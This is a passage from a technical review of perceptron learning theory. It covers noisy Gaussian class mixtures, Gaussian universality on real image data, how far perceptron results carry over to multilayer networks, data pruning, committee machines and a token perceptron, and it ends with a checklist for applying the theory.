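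Under reward-based learning, they find that noise has no fixed effect. The average correction is proportional to S(w·x)S(−w·x), which is largest when the student is equally likely to give either answer. A student that gives the wrong answer with high probability almost never tries the other one, so its error is rarely corrected. Noise can therefore move inputs into or out of the range where the student learns from them.

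For example, when |μ| = 1 and the student has |w| = 4 and r = 0.5, raising σ from 0.1 to 1 increases F from 0.11 to 0.32 under logistic learning, so the student turns almost three times as fast. Under reward-based learning, F falls from 0.19 to 0.15 and the student turns more slowly. If the student already classified almost every input correctly and with high confidence, more noise would raise F under both rules.

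The direction of the noise also affects how quickly the weights align. Schmid and Murray set the variance along μ to 1 + ε and the variance at right angles to it to 1 − ε, and found that a larger ε slows alignment under both rules. In the flow equation, the weights shrink fastest in the noisiest directions, so a larger ε makes the useful part of the weight vector, which lies along μ, shrink faster and the useless part shrink more slowly.

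In their introduction, they describe this result differently, writing that noise along the separating direction slows learning, and noise at right angles to it speeds learning up, "for SL but not for RL" (supervised but not reinforcement learning). But their results show both effects under both rules. The two rules differ in their response to noise that is equal in all directions.

"Speed" in these results means the time until r reaches 0.8, not the time to reach a given accuracy. With |μ| = 1, a student at r = 0.8 has an error of 5.5% if σ = 0.5, 21.2% if σ = 1 and 34.5% if σ = 2. A student trained on noisier data may reach this alignment sooner and still classify far worse.

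Noise also speeds up forgetting. Schmid and Murray trained a student with 500 inputs to 80% alignment on one pair of clouds and then trained it on up to nine further pairs. Its alignment with the original direction decayed exponentially with the number of new tasks. The decay was faster with more noise, and its rate was similar under both rules.

### The test on handwritten digits

Schmid and Murray also trained a perceptron to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1. They first passed the images through 1,440 Gabor filters, which respond to edges of different orientations and widths. They then measured the mean and covariance of each class and used them in the flow equation to predict accuracy on new images throughout training. The prediction closely matched the real curve, and results were similar for raw pixels. It also matched the slower changes in the student's direction after accuracy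 had levelled off, which is a harder test because many directions separate these digits well.

The experiment tests whether the mean and covariance of each class are enough to predict learning, and for 0 and 1 they are. But Hajnal's linear program separates these two digits without error in the full set of 70,000 images, so the experiment does not test the case that motivated the paper, in which no hyperplane separates the classes. A pair such as 3 and 5, which no hyperplane separates in the training set, would test both points.

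Schmid and Murray warn that agreement may be worse for more complex inputs, especially late in training. They cite earlier work in which a perceptron first learned from the means and covariances of its inputs and only later from finer details of their distribution.

### The curve for a limited number of examples

In *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) calculate how many stored examples a student needs, which the flow equation does not give. They let N and P grow in a fixed ratio α = P/N and prove formulas for any convex loss with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Their simulations with 1,000 inputs agree closely with the formulas.

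With equally common classes, the best possible curve needs no elaborate calculation. Take |μ| = 1 and apply Hebb's rule. After P examples, the sum of the labelled inputs has a length of about P along μ and about σ√(PN) at right angles to it, so

tan θ = σ/√α and r² = α/(α + σ²)

Mignacco and colleagues show that this simple rule reaches the Bayes-optimal error. When the clouds are round, the sum of labelled inputs contains all the information in the examples about the direction of μ.

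A similar calculation for least squares without a penalty gives r² = (α − 1)/(α + σ²) for α > 1. The table compares the two rules at σ = 1.

| Examples per weight, α | Hebb's rule (best possible) | Least squares, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.7% | 28.2% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 17.0% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Least squares eventually outperforms Hebb's rule with a perceptron teacher, but here it is worse at every α, because its correction for input covariance can help only if the clouds are elongated.

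Hebb's rule also converges faster with overlapping classes than with a perceptron teacher. At σ = 1, its excess over the minimum error is about 0.12/α, while its error with a perceptron teacher falls as 0.40/√α. The angle shrinks at the same rate in both cases, but with overlapping classes a small angle adds an error proportional to its square, because a slight tilt of the boundary corrects almost as many classifications as it makes wrong.

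The same formula shows that noise increases the number of examples needed to learn. Even the best method needs α = 1.78σ² to reach r = 0.8. With 1,000 inputs that is about 1,800 examples at σ = 1 and 7,100 at σ = 2. Schmid and Murray's noisy students align sooner only because the learning rate in the theory is close to zero, so the noise averages out over the many examples a student sees before its weights change noticeably.

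### Penalties, class sizes and separable samples

For equally common classes, Mignacco and colleagues find that the best penalty is infinitely strong. A strong penalty makes the weights short, but their length does not affect the classification. Short weights keep all the weighted sums close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line, and minimising it gives the same direction as Hebb's rule.

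This result depends on the classes being exactly the same size. If 20% of examples are positive, a very strong penalty leaves only the threshold term to fit the data, and the student assigns every input to the larger class. The best penalty is then finite, and the square and logistic losses both stay above the Bayes-optimal error, though Hebb's rule with a well-chosen threshold still reaches that error. Random samples are rarely perfectly balanced, so a large enough penalty failed even in simulations with 10,000 inputs and equally likely classes.

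Small samples are separable even when the classes overlap. At |μ| = σ, the formula of Mignacco and colleagues gives a limit of α ≈ 3.7 for equal classes. A perceptron with 1,000 inputs can therefore fit about 3,700 examples perfectly, although the best classifier would mislabel almost 600 of them.

Camilli and colleagues extend the theory to other penalties, including a smooth version of the sum of absolute weights, and to students drawn at random at a non-zero temperature. When their upper and lower bounds coincide, they recover the error formula of Mignacco and colleagues. They check the bounds numerically at |μ| = σ, where the separability threshold is α = 3.7. Both values they test, α = 1 and α = 3, are below it, so the checks do not cover samples that no hyperplane can separate. They describe the two values as lying on either side of a threshold at α = 2, but that is the threshold for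 random labels.

### When Gaussian data predict real learning curves

A perceptron responds only to a weighted sum of its inputs, and by the central limit theorem this sum is often nearly Gaussian even though real inputs are not. Real and Gaussian data can therefore give matching results, which researchers call Gaussian universality. How far this agreement extends depends on the loss, the labels and the error measure.

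In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) replaced real data with a single Gaussian distribution that had the same covariance and the same correlations between inputs and labels. For ridge regression, this predicted the squared error very well on two tasks: distinguishing odd from even MNIST digits, and clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. The finer shape of the distribution hardly matters here because squared error depends on the data almost entirely through covariances and correlations.

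The method failed to predict the share of misclassified clothing images. It also failed for logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and other objects, where the student's weighted sums deviated from a Gaussian distribution, particularly in the tails. It worked for artificial images that a generative network had produced and another neural network had labelled. Both the images and the labels differed from those in the CIFAR-10 test, so the comparison does not show which caused the failure.

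Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues found a much closer match in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022). They gave random labels to MNIST, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, applied standard transformations to the pixels, and trained linear classifiers on the results. The training loss was indistinguishable from that of a single Gaussian cloud. They proved that with random labels the positions of the clusters do not matter, provided all clusters have the same covariance. They also constructed a case with very different covariances in which the loss deviates slightly.

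This supports applying storage calculations such as Gardner's to real images, but it is not evidence about learning curves because random labels contain no rule to learn.

For real labels, modelling the inputs as several Gaussian clusters works better than using just one. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) derives an exact formula for the learning curve with any fixed number of clusters, each with its own mean and covariance, and reports that it captures learning curves for two-class tasks on real data. The single-cluster model may therefore fail partly because it merges the classes.

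*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) identifies when even one cloud per class is not enough. In its model, each input combines many independent factors, only a few of them related to the label. For one cloud per class to be enough, these informative factors must be Gaussian within each class, because the student puts substantial weight on each of them and their shape remains visible in the weighted sum. The unrelated factors can have almost any distribution, because the student adds up a large number of them.

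The effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that one factor carries all the information and equals ys + e, where y is the label, s is the signal strength, and e is +1 or −1 at random. A Gaussian model with the same means and variances predicts an error of H(s) for a perfectly aligned student.

- At s = 1.5 it predicts 6.7%. The true error is zero, because the factor always has the same sign as the label.
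- At s = 0.5 it predicts 30.9%. The true error is 50%, because the factor has the wrong sign half the time.

Mai and Liao also find that a student trained with the square loss cannot exploit such shapes. Its error on any test set is the same whether it is trained on the real mixture or on the matching Gaussian mixture. The square loss is the best choice when the clouds are Gaussian, but not in general.

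Dandi and colleagues had earlier proved universality for mixtures by assuming that the student's weighted sum is Gaussian within each class. Mai and Liao object that nobody can verify this assumption from the data distribution alone. After training, however, a practitioner can easily check it by plotting the student's weighted sums on held-out examples, separately for each class. If either histogram is clearly not bell-shaped, the Gaussian error formula is unreliable for that student.

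### What the model still assumes

Dropping the teacher removes the assumption that the classes are linearly separable but keeps the assumption that the best boundary is a hyperplane. The best boundary between two round clouds of equal size is a hyperplane, so this version of the model describes overlapping classes but not curved boundaries.

When the clouds have different covariances, the best boundary is curved. Schmid and Murray's general equation still predicts how a perceptron learns in that case, but the perceptron can no longer match the best classifier. The analysis is also restricted to one cloud per class. In a noisy version of XOR, each class consists of two clouds at opposite corners of a square, so both classes have their mean at the centre, and neither Hebb's rule nor least squares finds a useful direction.

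The model also assumes that the examples are independent, that every input is labeled with the cloud it came from, and that new inputs come from the same clouds in the same proportions.

When two clouds overlap, no classifier can have an error below a certain minimum, and this includes a multilayer network of any size. The residual error of a student that cannot match its teacher is different, because extra inputs or hidden units can remove it.

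## Deciding what carries over to multilayer networks

Hidden units can remove a residual error because they give the last layer, itself a perceptron, new features as inputs. Some researchers therefore apply perceptron theory only to the last layer and treat the features as fixed. Others use one perceptron learning from another as a simplified model of the whole network, which leaves out how the network learns its features. A formula that is accurate for the last layer can be badly wrong for the whole network, so it is worth checking first how a paper uses the theory.

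### The last layer on fixed features

For the last layer of a network, N is the number of features, not the number of pixels or total weights, and α is the number of examples per feature. Separability also depends on the features. XOR, for example, became linearly separable when the product of its inputs was added as a feature, so calling a task linearly separable means little unless the features are specified.

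Features are fixed if the earlier layers are random and never trained, or if someone trains only a new last layer on top of a trained network. They can also be nearly fixed when every layer is trained, which Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) describe as the lazy regime in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. In an extremely wide network with the standard scaling of weights, each weight barely moves during training, and the network behaves like a linear student with a fixed set of features. In the rich regime, the features adapt to the task, and the network may need far fewer examples. The regime depends on the size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width, and real networks are often far from the lazy limit.

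Researchers can get a good indication of the regime by training one new last layer on the features of the untrained network and another on the features of the trained network. If the second has a much lower test error, the network has learned useful features, and a theory that assumes fixed features does not describe its training.

Even when the features are fixed, the number of hidden units can be a misleading value for N. Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer network on images of clothing and then fitted a new last layer to its 2,352 hidden features. The features became more redundant during training, and after 200 passes through the data they varied in only 380 independent directions. By Cover's count, a hyperplane could separate about 760 randomly labelled images, compared with about 4,700 if N were the number of hidden units.

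The labels of the full data set had already shaped these features, so the learning curve of the new last layer shows how many examples it takes to reuse the features. The network may have needed many more to learn them. The theory also matched the experiment less closely when the new training set approached the size of the full data set. In the theory, a student with enough examples recovers the teacher and makes no errors, whereas the error on real images stays above zero.

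Trained features can be worse than random ones. In a test on artificial images, Loureiro and colleagues found that a last layer did better on features from an untrained network than on features from the same network early in training.

In *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, Ariosto (2024) derives an upper bound on the generalisation error of deep networks with an optimised last layer. The bound depends on the size of that layer, not on the total number of weights, and is several orders of magnitude tighter than a classical bound. This supports counting features instead of weights, but an upper bound does not show that a network's error follows the perceptron's curve.

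### A hidden layer is not always enough

Mace and Coolen trained a small network on one task that a perceptron can learn and on another that it cannot. The network had 15 inputs, each +1 or −1, ten hidden units and one output, and training adjusted the weights in both layers. The labels came from a random perceptron in the first task and were the parity of the input, the product of all 15 components, in the second. The network learned the linearly separable task but failed on parity, which according to Mace and Coolen requires at least as many hidden units as inputs.

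Training drew on all 32,768 possible inputs, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure. The shortage of hidden units may not be the whole explanation either, because a larger network might have been able to represent parity and still have failed to learn it. Parity is uncorrelated with every product of fewer than 15 inputs, so it is almost impossible to tell from small changes to the weights which direction is better.

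Mace and Coolen ran the experiment to show that repeated training runs of a multilayer network give similar error curves, which suggests that statistical mechanics can describe them. This is a weaker claim than saying that the perceptron's curve applies to multilayer networks.

### How a quadratic student learns in stages

A fixed set of features can include nonlinear ones. In *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky (1999) calculated the learning curve of a student whose features are the N inputs and all products of two inputs, about 500,000 products when N = 1,000. The student is the maximum-stability perceptron in this larger space. Training and prediction need only the inner product of two feature vectors, which a simple formula called a kernel computes directly from the inputs, so there is no need to list the products of inputs.

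The teacher is a perceptron in the same space, so the rule is realisable for this student even though it is not linearly separable in the original inputs. Let b be the share of the variance in the teacher's weighted sum that comes from the linear terms. The student learns in two stages.

1. When P is proportional to N, there are enough examples to learn the N linear weights but far too few for the N²/2 quadratic ones. The unlearned quadratic part acts as noise, and the error levels off at arccos(√b)/π. For b = 0.5 this plateau is at 25%.
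2. When P is proportional to N², the student learns the quadratic weights too. The error then falls to zero as about 0.25/(P/N²).

The plateau follows the same formula as the residual error of a perceptron that receives only a share b of its teacher's inputs. With M = N²/2 features, the final decay of 0.25/(P/N²) is approximately 0.5005/(P/M), which is the maximum-stability curve with M in place of N.

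With 1,000 inputs and b = 0.5, tens of thousands of examples bring the student's error close to 25%. Reaching 1% takes about 25 million, compared with about 50,000 for a maximum-stability student of a linear rule. If the features also include products of three or more inputs, the learning curve has more plateaus. Someone who measured only part of the curve could easily mistake a plateau for a residual error.

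The extra features do little harm when the rule is simple. When Dietrich and colleagues gave the same quadratic student an ordinary perceptron teacher, it still learned from a number of examples proportional to N, despite having about N²/2 adjustable weights. Its error fell more slowly, though, as α^(−2/3) instead of 1/α. The kernel gives each product only a small influence, so the student uses the products mainly to fit individual training examples and relies on the linear terms for new inputs.

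The final stage also depends on where the inputs lie. If no inputs lie within a certain distance of the teacher's boundary, the quadratic student's error falls roughly as exp(−c(P/N²)²), where c depends on that distance. Changing only the inputs thus replaces a power law with a much faster decay, so even the general form of the learning curve depends on the inputs as well as the network.

### Exponents on real images

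Many measured learning curves approximately follow a power law, with error proportional to P^(−β). In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) trained kernel students on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured a β of about 0.4 for MNIST and about 0.1 for CIFAR-10. These values barely differed between the two kernels they used, or between students that minimised squared error and support vector machines.

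| Student and task | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron teacher, student that fits every example | 1 | 2 times as much |
| Perceptron teacher, quadratic student | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| Perceptron teacher, Hebb's rule | 0.5 | 4 times |
| MNIST, kernel student | 0.4 | 5.7 times |
| CIFAR-10, kernel student | 0.1 | about 1,000 times |

The exponent of 1 does not carry over to these students or describe typical deep networks. Spigler and colleagues quote measured exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for image classification on ImageNet, about 0.3 for speech recognition, and 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling.

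To explain such small values, they replaced the perceptron teacher with a random smooth function. If the student can follow fine enough detail, the exponent is roughly 2s/d, where s is the number of continuous derivatives the function has and d is the input dimension. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so an exponent of 0.4 would require about 157 derivatives, which is implausible. But the images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The distance between nearest neighbours shrinks with the number of images as it would in about 15 dimensions, and with d = 15, three derivatives are enough. For CIFAR-10, the effective dimension is about 35.

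Spigler and colleagues also predicted the exponents without assuming a particular smoothness. They broke the real labels down into components that the kernel can represent and measured how quickly the components shrink. With P examples, the student learns roughly the first P components, and the error comes from the rest. This gave 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, which they describe as good agreement with the measurements. The agreement for CIFAR-10 is less impressive in terms of data, because halving the error takes about 20,000 times as many examples at the predicted exponent of 0.07, compared with 1,000 times at the measured 0.1.

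This picture resembles the quadratic student, but with a long series of small stages instead of two. A perceptron teacher has N weights of similar importance, and once P is several times N, the student is refining all of them. A real rule has finer and finer details, each of which takes more examples to learn, so the error falls more slowly.

### The perceptron phase of training

Learning curves over training time have more in common with the theory. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2019) introduced a teacher for structured data. It draws a small number D of hidden coordinates and uses a fixed nonlinear transformation to turn them into an input with many more components. A two-layer network computes the label from the hidden coordinates alone. This "hidden manifold" imitates images, which have many pixels but far fewer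 independent ways to vary.

Goldt and colleagues trained two-layer students with different numbers of hidden units on this model and on real images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects. In every case, the students first improved until they all had about the same error as a student with one hidden unit. They stayed on this plateau for a while, and then the larger students reached lower errors.

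In the student-teacher model of a two-layer network, all the student's hidden units initially learn roughly the same thing. Later, each comes to match a particular unit of the teacher, which physicists call specialisation. Until then, the student behaves much like one with a single hidden unit, which is close to a perceptron. A perceptron can therefore be a fair model of a two-layer network early in training, even if it is a poor model of the trained network.

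Goldt and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which 100 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a single pass. Many images were either easy, with nearly all the networks classifying them correctly, or hard, with nearly all getting them wrong. No such easy and hard examples appeared when a teacher network labelled structureless Gaussian inputs, but they did appear with structured inputs, even when the teacher was otherwise similar.

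### Data pruning as a test case

Data pruning means discarding part of a training set before training. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, used a perceptron teacher to calculate which examples to keep and then tested the predictions on deep networks. Their model works as follows:

1. The teacher labels a pool of random inputs.
2. A probe student trains briefly on the pool and gives each example a margin, y(w_probe·x). A small margin marks a hard example, one close to the probe's hyperplane or on its wrong side.
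3. A new perceptron trains only on the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.

They calculated the final error with the replica method, treating the probe as a random vector at a fixed angle to the teacher. Simulations with 200 inputs matched the calculation.

It is better to keep the hardest examples when the pool has many per weight, and the easiest when it has few. The derivation of Hebb's rule suggests why. An input near the teacher's hyperplane has almost no component along the teacher's weight vector, so it provides little information about that vector's direction early in training. Once the student is roughly aligned with the teacher, easy examples add no new information, and only those near the hyperplane can correct it.

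If f stays fixed as the pool grows, the error eventually falls as 1/α, as it does without pruning. If f shrinks instead, and the probe is perfectly aligned with the teacher, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

The difference comes from how much information each example provides. With random examples, the logarithm of the version space's volume falls by only 0.050 per example at α = 20, and by less at larger α. With the best pruning, the fall approaches 1 per example. A yes-or-no label can provide at most ln 2, or 0.69, on average, so the rest comes from the selection, which uses a perfect probe with the same weights as the teacher. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that the probe contributes this information.

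A real probe is imperfect, so the examples closest to its hyperplane are not the ones closest to the teacher's. This limits how far pruning can go. For large pools, keeping less than 24% of the examples has no further benefit if the probe is at 10° to the teacher, and the limit rises to 46% at 20°, even though these probes have errors of only 5.6% and 11.1%. With an imperfect probe, the student's error goes back to falling as a power law.

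On images, several of these predictions held:

- For a deep network on CIFAR-10, the better strategy changed from keeping easy images to keeping hard ones as the data set grew.
- On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of house numbers, the error fell faster than the power law for unpruned data when pruning became more aggressive as the data set grew.
- On the house numbers, a probe trained for 4 passes through the data led back to a power law, while one trained for 40 passes did not.

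The gains on ImageNet were modest. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking images, and most did poorly there. With the best of them, including a new method that needs no labels, a network trained on about 80% of the images performed about as well as one trained on all of them. Networks that had already learned good features from other images tolerated much more pruning, and fine-tuning one of them on 10% of CIFAR-10 worked as well as fine-tuning it on the whole dataset.

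Real images introduce some complications that are absent from the model. Every ranking method worsened class imbalance, which reduced accuracy, so the researchers had to rebalance the classes. For the house numbers, they subtracted a residual error of 1.1% to make the power law visible.

Keeping the hardest examples would also concentrate wrong labels. Suppose 1% of a large pool is mislabelled and a perfect probe selects the hardest 10%. Every mislabelled example has a negative margin, so all of them are kept, and one in ten of the kept labels is wrong. The noiseless theory therefore cannot justify keeping the hardest examples in a carelessly labelled data set.

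The theory's main success was predicting when to switch from easy to hard examples, which earlier experiments had missed. The evidence for exponential decay is weaker. The measured curves bend below a power law, but they cover a limited range of data sizes, and the calculation predicts a return to a power law for any imperfect probe. Pruning doesn't remove the need to collect a large pool first. It mainly saves training time, and it saves labelling only if the ranking method doesn't need labels.

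### A later case: pruning weights

Koyuncu (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit*, starts with the same perceptron teacher but removes weights instead of examples. If a large perceptron's weight vector points in a random direction, removing the 40% of weights smallest in magnitude turns the vector by only 10.8°, because those weights account for less than 4% of its squared length.

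This suggests a way to save computation. The network first computes a partial sum from the large weights and gives its output immediately if the sum is far from zero. Otherwise it adds the remaining terms. Koyuncu proves that, for large networks, saving a share g of the computation raises the error by at most (2g/q)^A, where q is the share of weights that may be skipped. The exponent A grows as the pruned student becomes better aligned with the teacher. For q = 0.4 and a student with 3% error, A is about 6.4, so saving 10% of the computation adds at most 1.2 percentage points to the error.

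The perceptron teacher has a limited role in this result. Koyuncu cites the 1/α curve to describe how well the student has learned, but the bound would also hold for a student that learned more slowly. The bound does rely on the arccosine formula, however, and with an unrealisable rule the same error could correspond to a very different angle.

The extension to deep networks relies on the separate assumptions of independent random weights and extremely wide layers, so the single-perceptron theorem guarantees nothing about a trained deep network. Koyuncu presents the theory as a way to isolate mechanisms, and tests whether those mechanisms persist in pretrained models.

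### Teachers with hidden units

A more direct approach is to give the teacher hidden units too. The simplest example is a committee machine, which adds up the outputs of several perceptrons and applies a final function to the total. *Neural networks: from the perceptron to deep nets* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reviews the theory for a fixed number of hidden units and a very large number of inputs. In this theory, a table of overlaps between each student unit and each teacher unit replaces the single overlap r.

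If the student has the same form as the teacher, its units specialise only above a critical number of examples per input. With fewer examples, the student does no better than a linear model such as a perceptron. If the student has more hidden units than the teacher and also learns its output weights, several units can estimate the same teacher unit, and averaging them reduces the error. If the output weights are fixed, the extra units only add noise. The perceptron theory cannot predict either effect.

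Committee machines belong to a wider class called multi-index models, in which the label depends on the input only through a few weighted sums. A simple case is a continuous version of XOR, y = sign(z₁z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the input's components along two perpendicular directions. The label is uncorrelated with either component, so Hebb's rule learns nothing.

This teacher has b = 0 for the quadratic student, so the student does no better than chance until the number of examples is of order N². But only 2N numbers specify the two directions, so a student that can learn its own features could in principle succeed with a number of examples of order N. With 1,000 inputs, this would reduce the number of examples from millions to thousands. Feature learning can thus change the power of N in the number of examples needed, whereas a better learning rule for fixed features often changes only a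 constant. Gabrié and colleagues describe a similar contrast for clusters of inputs, where committee machines can separate some arrangements that students with random features cannot.

These calculations assume far fewer hidden units than inputs. In the late 1990s, Mace and Coolen called the case where both numbers grow together an unsolved problem. In 2023, Gabrié and colleagues still described deeper networks with layers of comparable size as a major challenge.

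*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) makes the target more realistic in a different way, by having it depend on local patches of the input. Very wide convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches, can learn such targets efficiently even in many dimensions. Favero also studies hierarchical data, which are built up as sentences are from phrases and words. The number of examples a generative model needs to learn these data grows only as a power of the input dimension. A perceptron teacher has neither local nor hierarchical structure, so it cannot be used to show the advantage of an architecture that exploits them.

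### A teacher for tokens

Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each one by a vector. Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026) extend the perceptron to this setting in *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*. The input is a sequence of N tokens, each a vector with d components. The teacher and student each multiply the token at each position by a separate d × d weight matrix and add up the results. Bocchi and colleagues let N and P grow at a fixed ratio α = P/N, while d and the vocabulary size stay finite.

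In one version the label is the exact direction of the teacher's output vector. Each label then provides d − 1 linear equations for the Nd² unknown weights, so the student can recover the teacher exactly once P(d − 1) exceeds Nd², or

α > d²/(d − 1)

For d = 10, the threshold is 11.1 examples per position. The error is zero beyond the threshold, whereas an ordinary perceptron's error only falls as 1/α. The perceptron's error falls slowly partly because each label shows only which side of a hyperplane an example is on, not a precise value.

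In the other version, the label is the vocabulary token closest to the teacher's output. The label again identifies only a region containing the output, so the problem resembles the classical perceptron. Using an approximation, Bocchi and colleagues find that the optimal student first learns the directions in which the vocabulary vectors vary most, even if the teacher treats all directions alike. Two vocabularies of the same size can therefore produce different learning curves.

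Although its inputs are tokens, this is still a one-layer network with fixed features and a rule that the student can represent. The tokens in a sequence are independent of one another, and separate matrices for each position replace attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. The results help in studying how the geometry of a vocabulary affects learning, but they do not predict how much text a language model needs.

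### A checklist

1. **Is the target realisable?** For a last layer, run the linear-programming test on the features, with enough examples that random labels would fail it. For a whole network, check whether the error levels off as the data set grows, and remember that a plateau may end. If a residual error remains, a formula that falls to zero is wrong for large data sets.
2. **Are the features fixed?** If they are, use the number of independent features as N. If training changes them, the perceptron curve applies at most to a last layer retrained afterwards, and it does not include the examples needed to learn the features.
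3. **Are the inputs structured?** Where Gaussian universality holds for the loss and labels in question, the theory needs only the inputs' means and covariances. Otherwise, a useful test is to train the same network on Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, labelled by a known teacher, and compare the curves.
4. **Does the claim concern an exponent, a ranking or a mechanism?** Exponents are the least likely to carry over, as the values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 show. A ranking of methods can reverse, as it did for AdaTron when a wedge replaced the perceptron teacher, so it needs a new comparison on the actual task. A mechanism has the best chance, but someone should vary the supposed cause in a real network and see whether the effect follows, as Sorscher and colleagues did by training their probe for longer.
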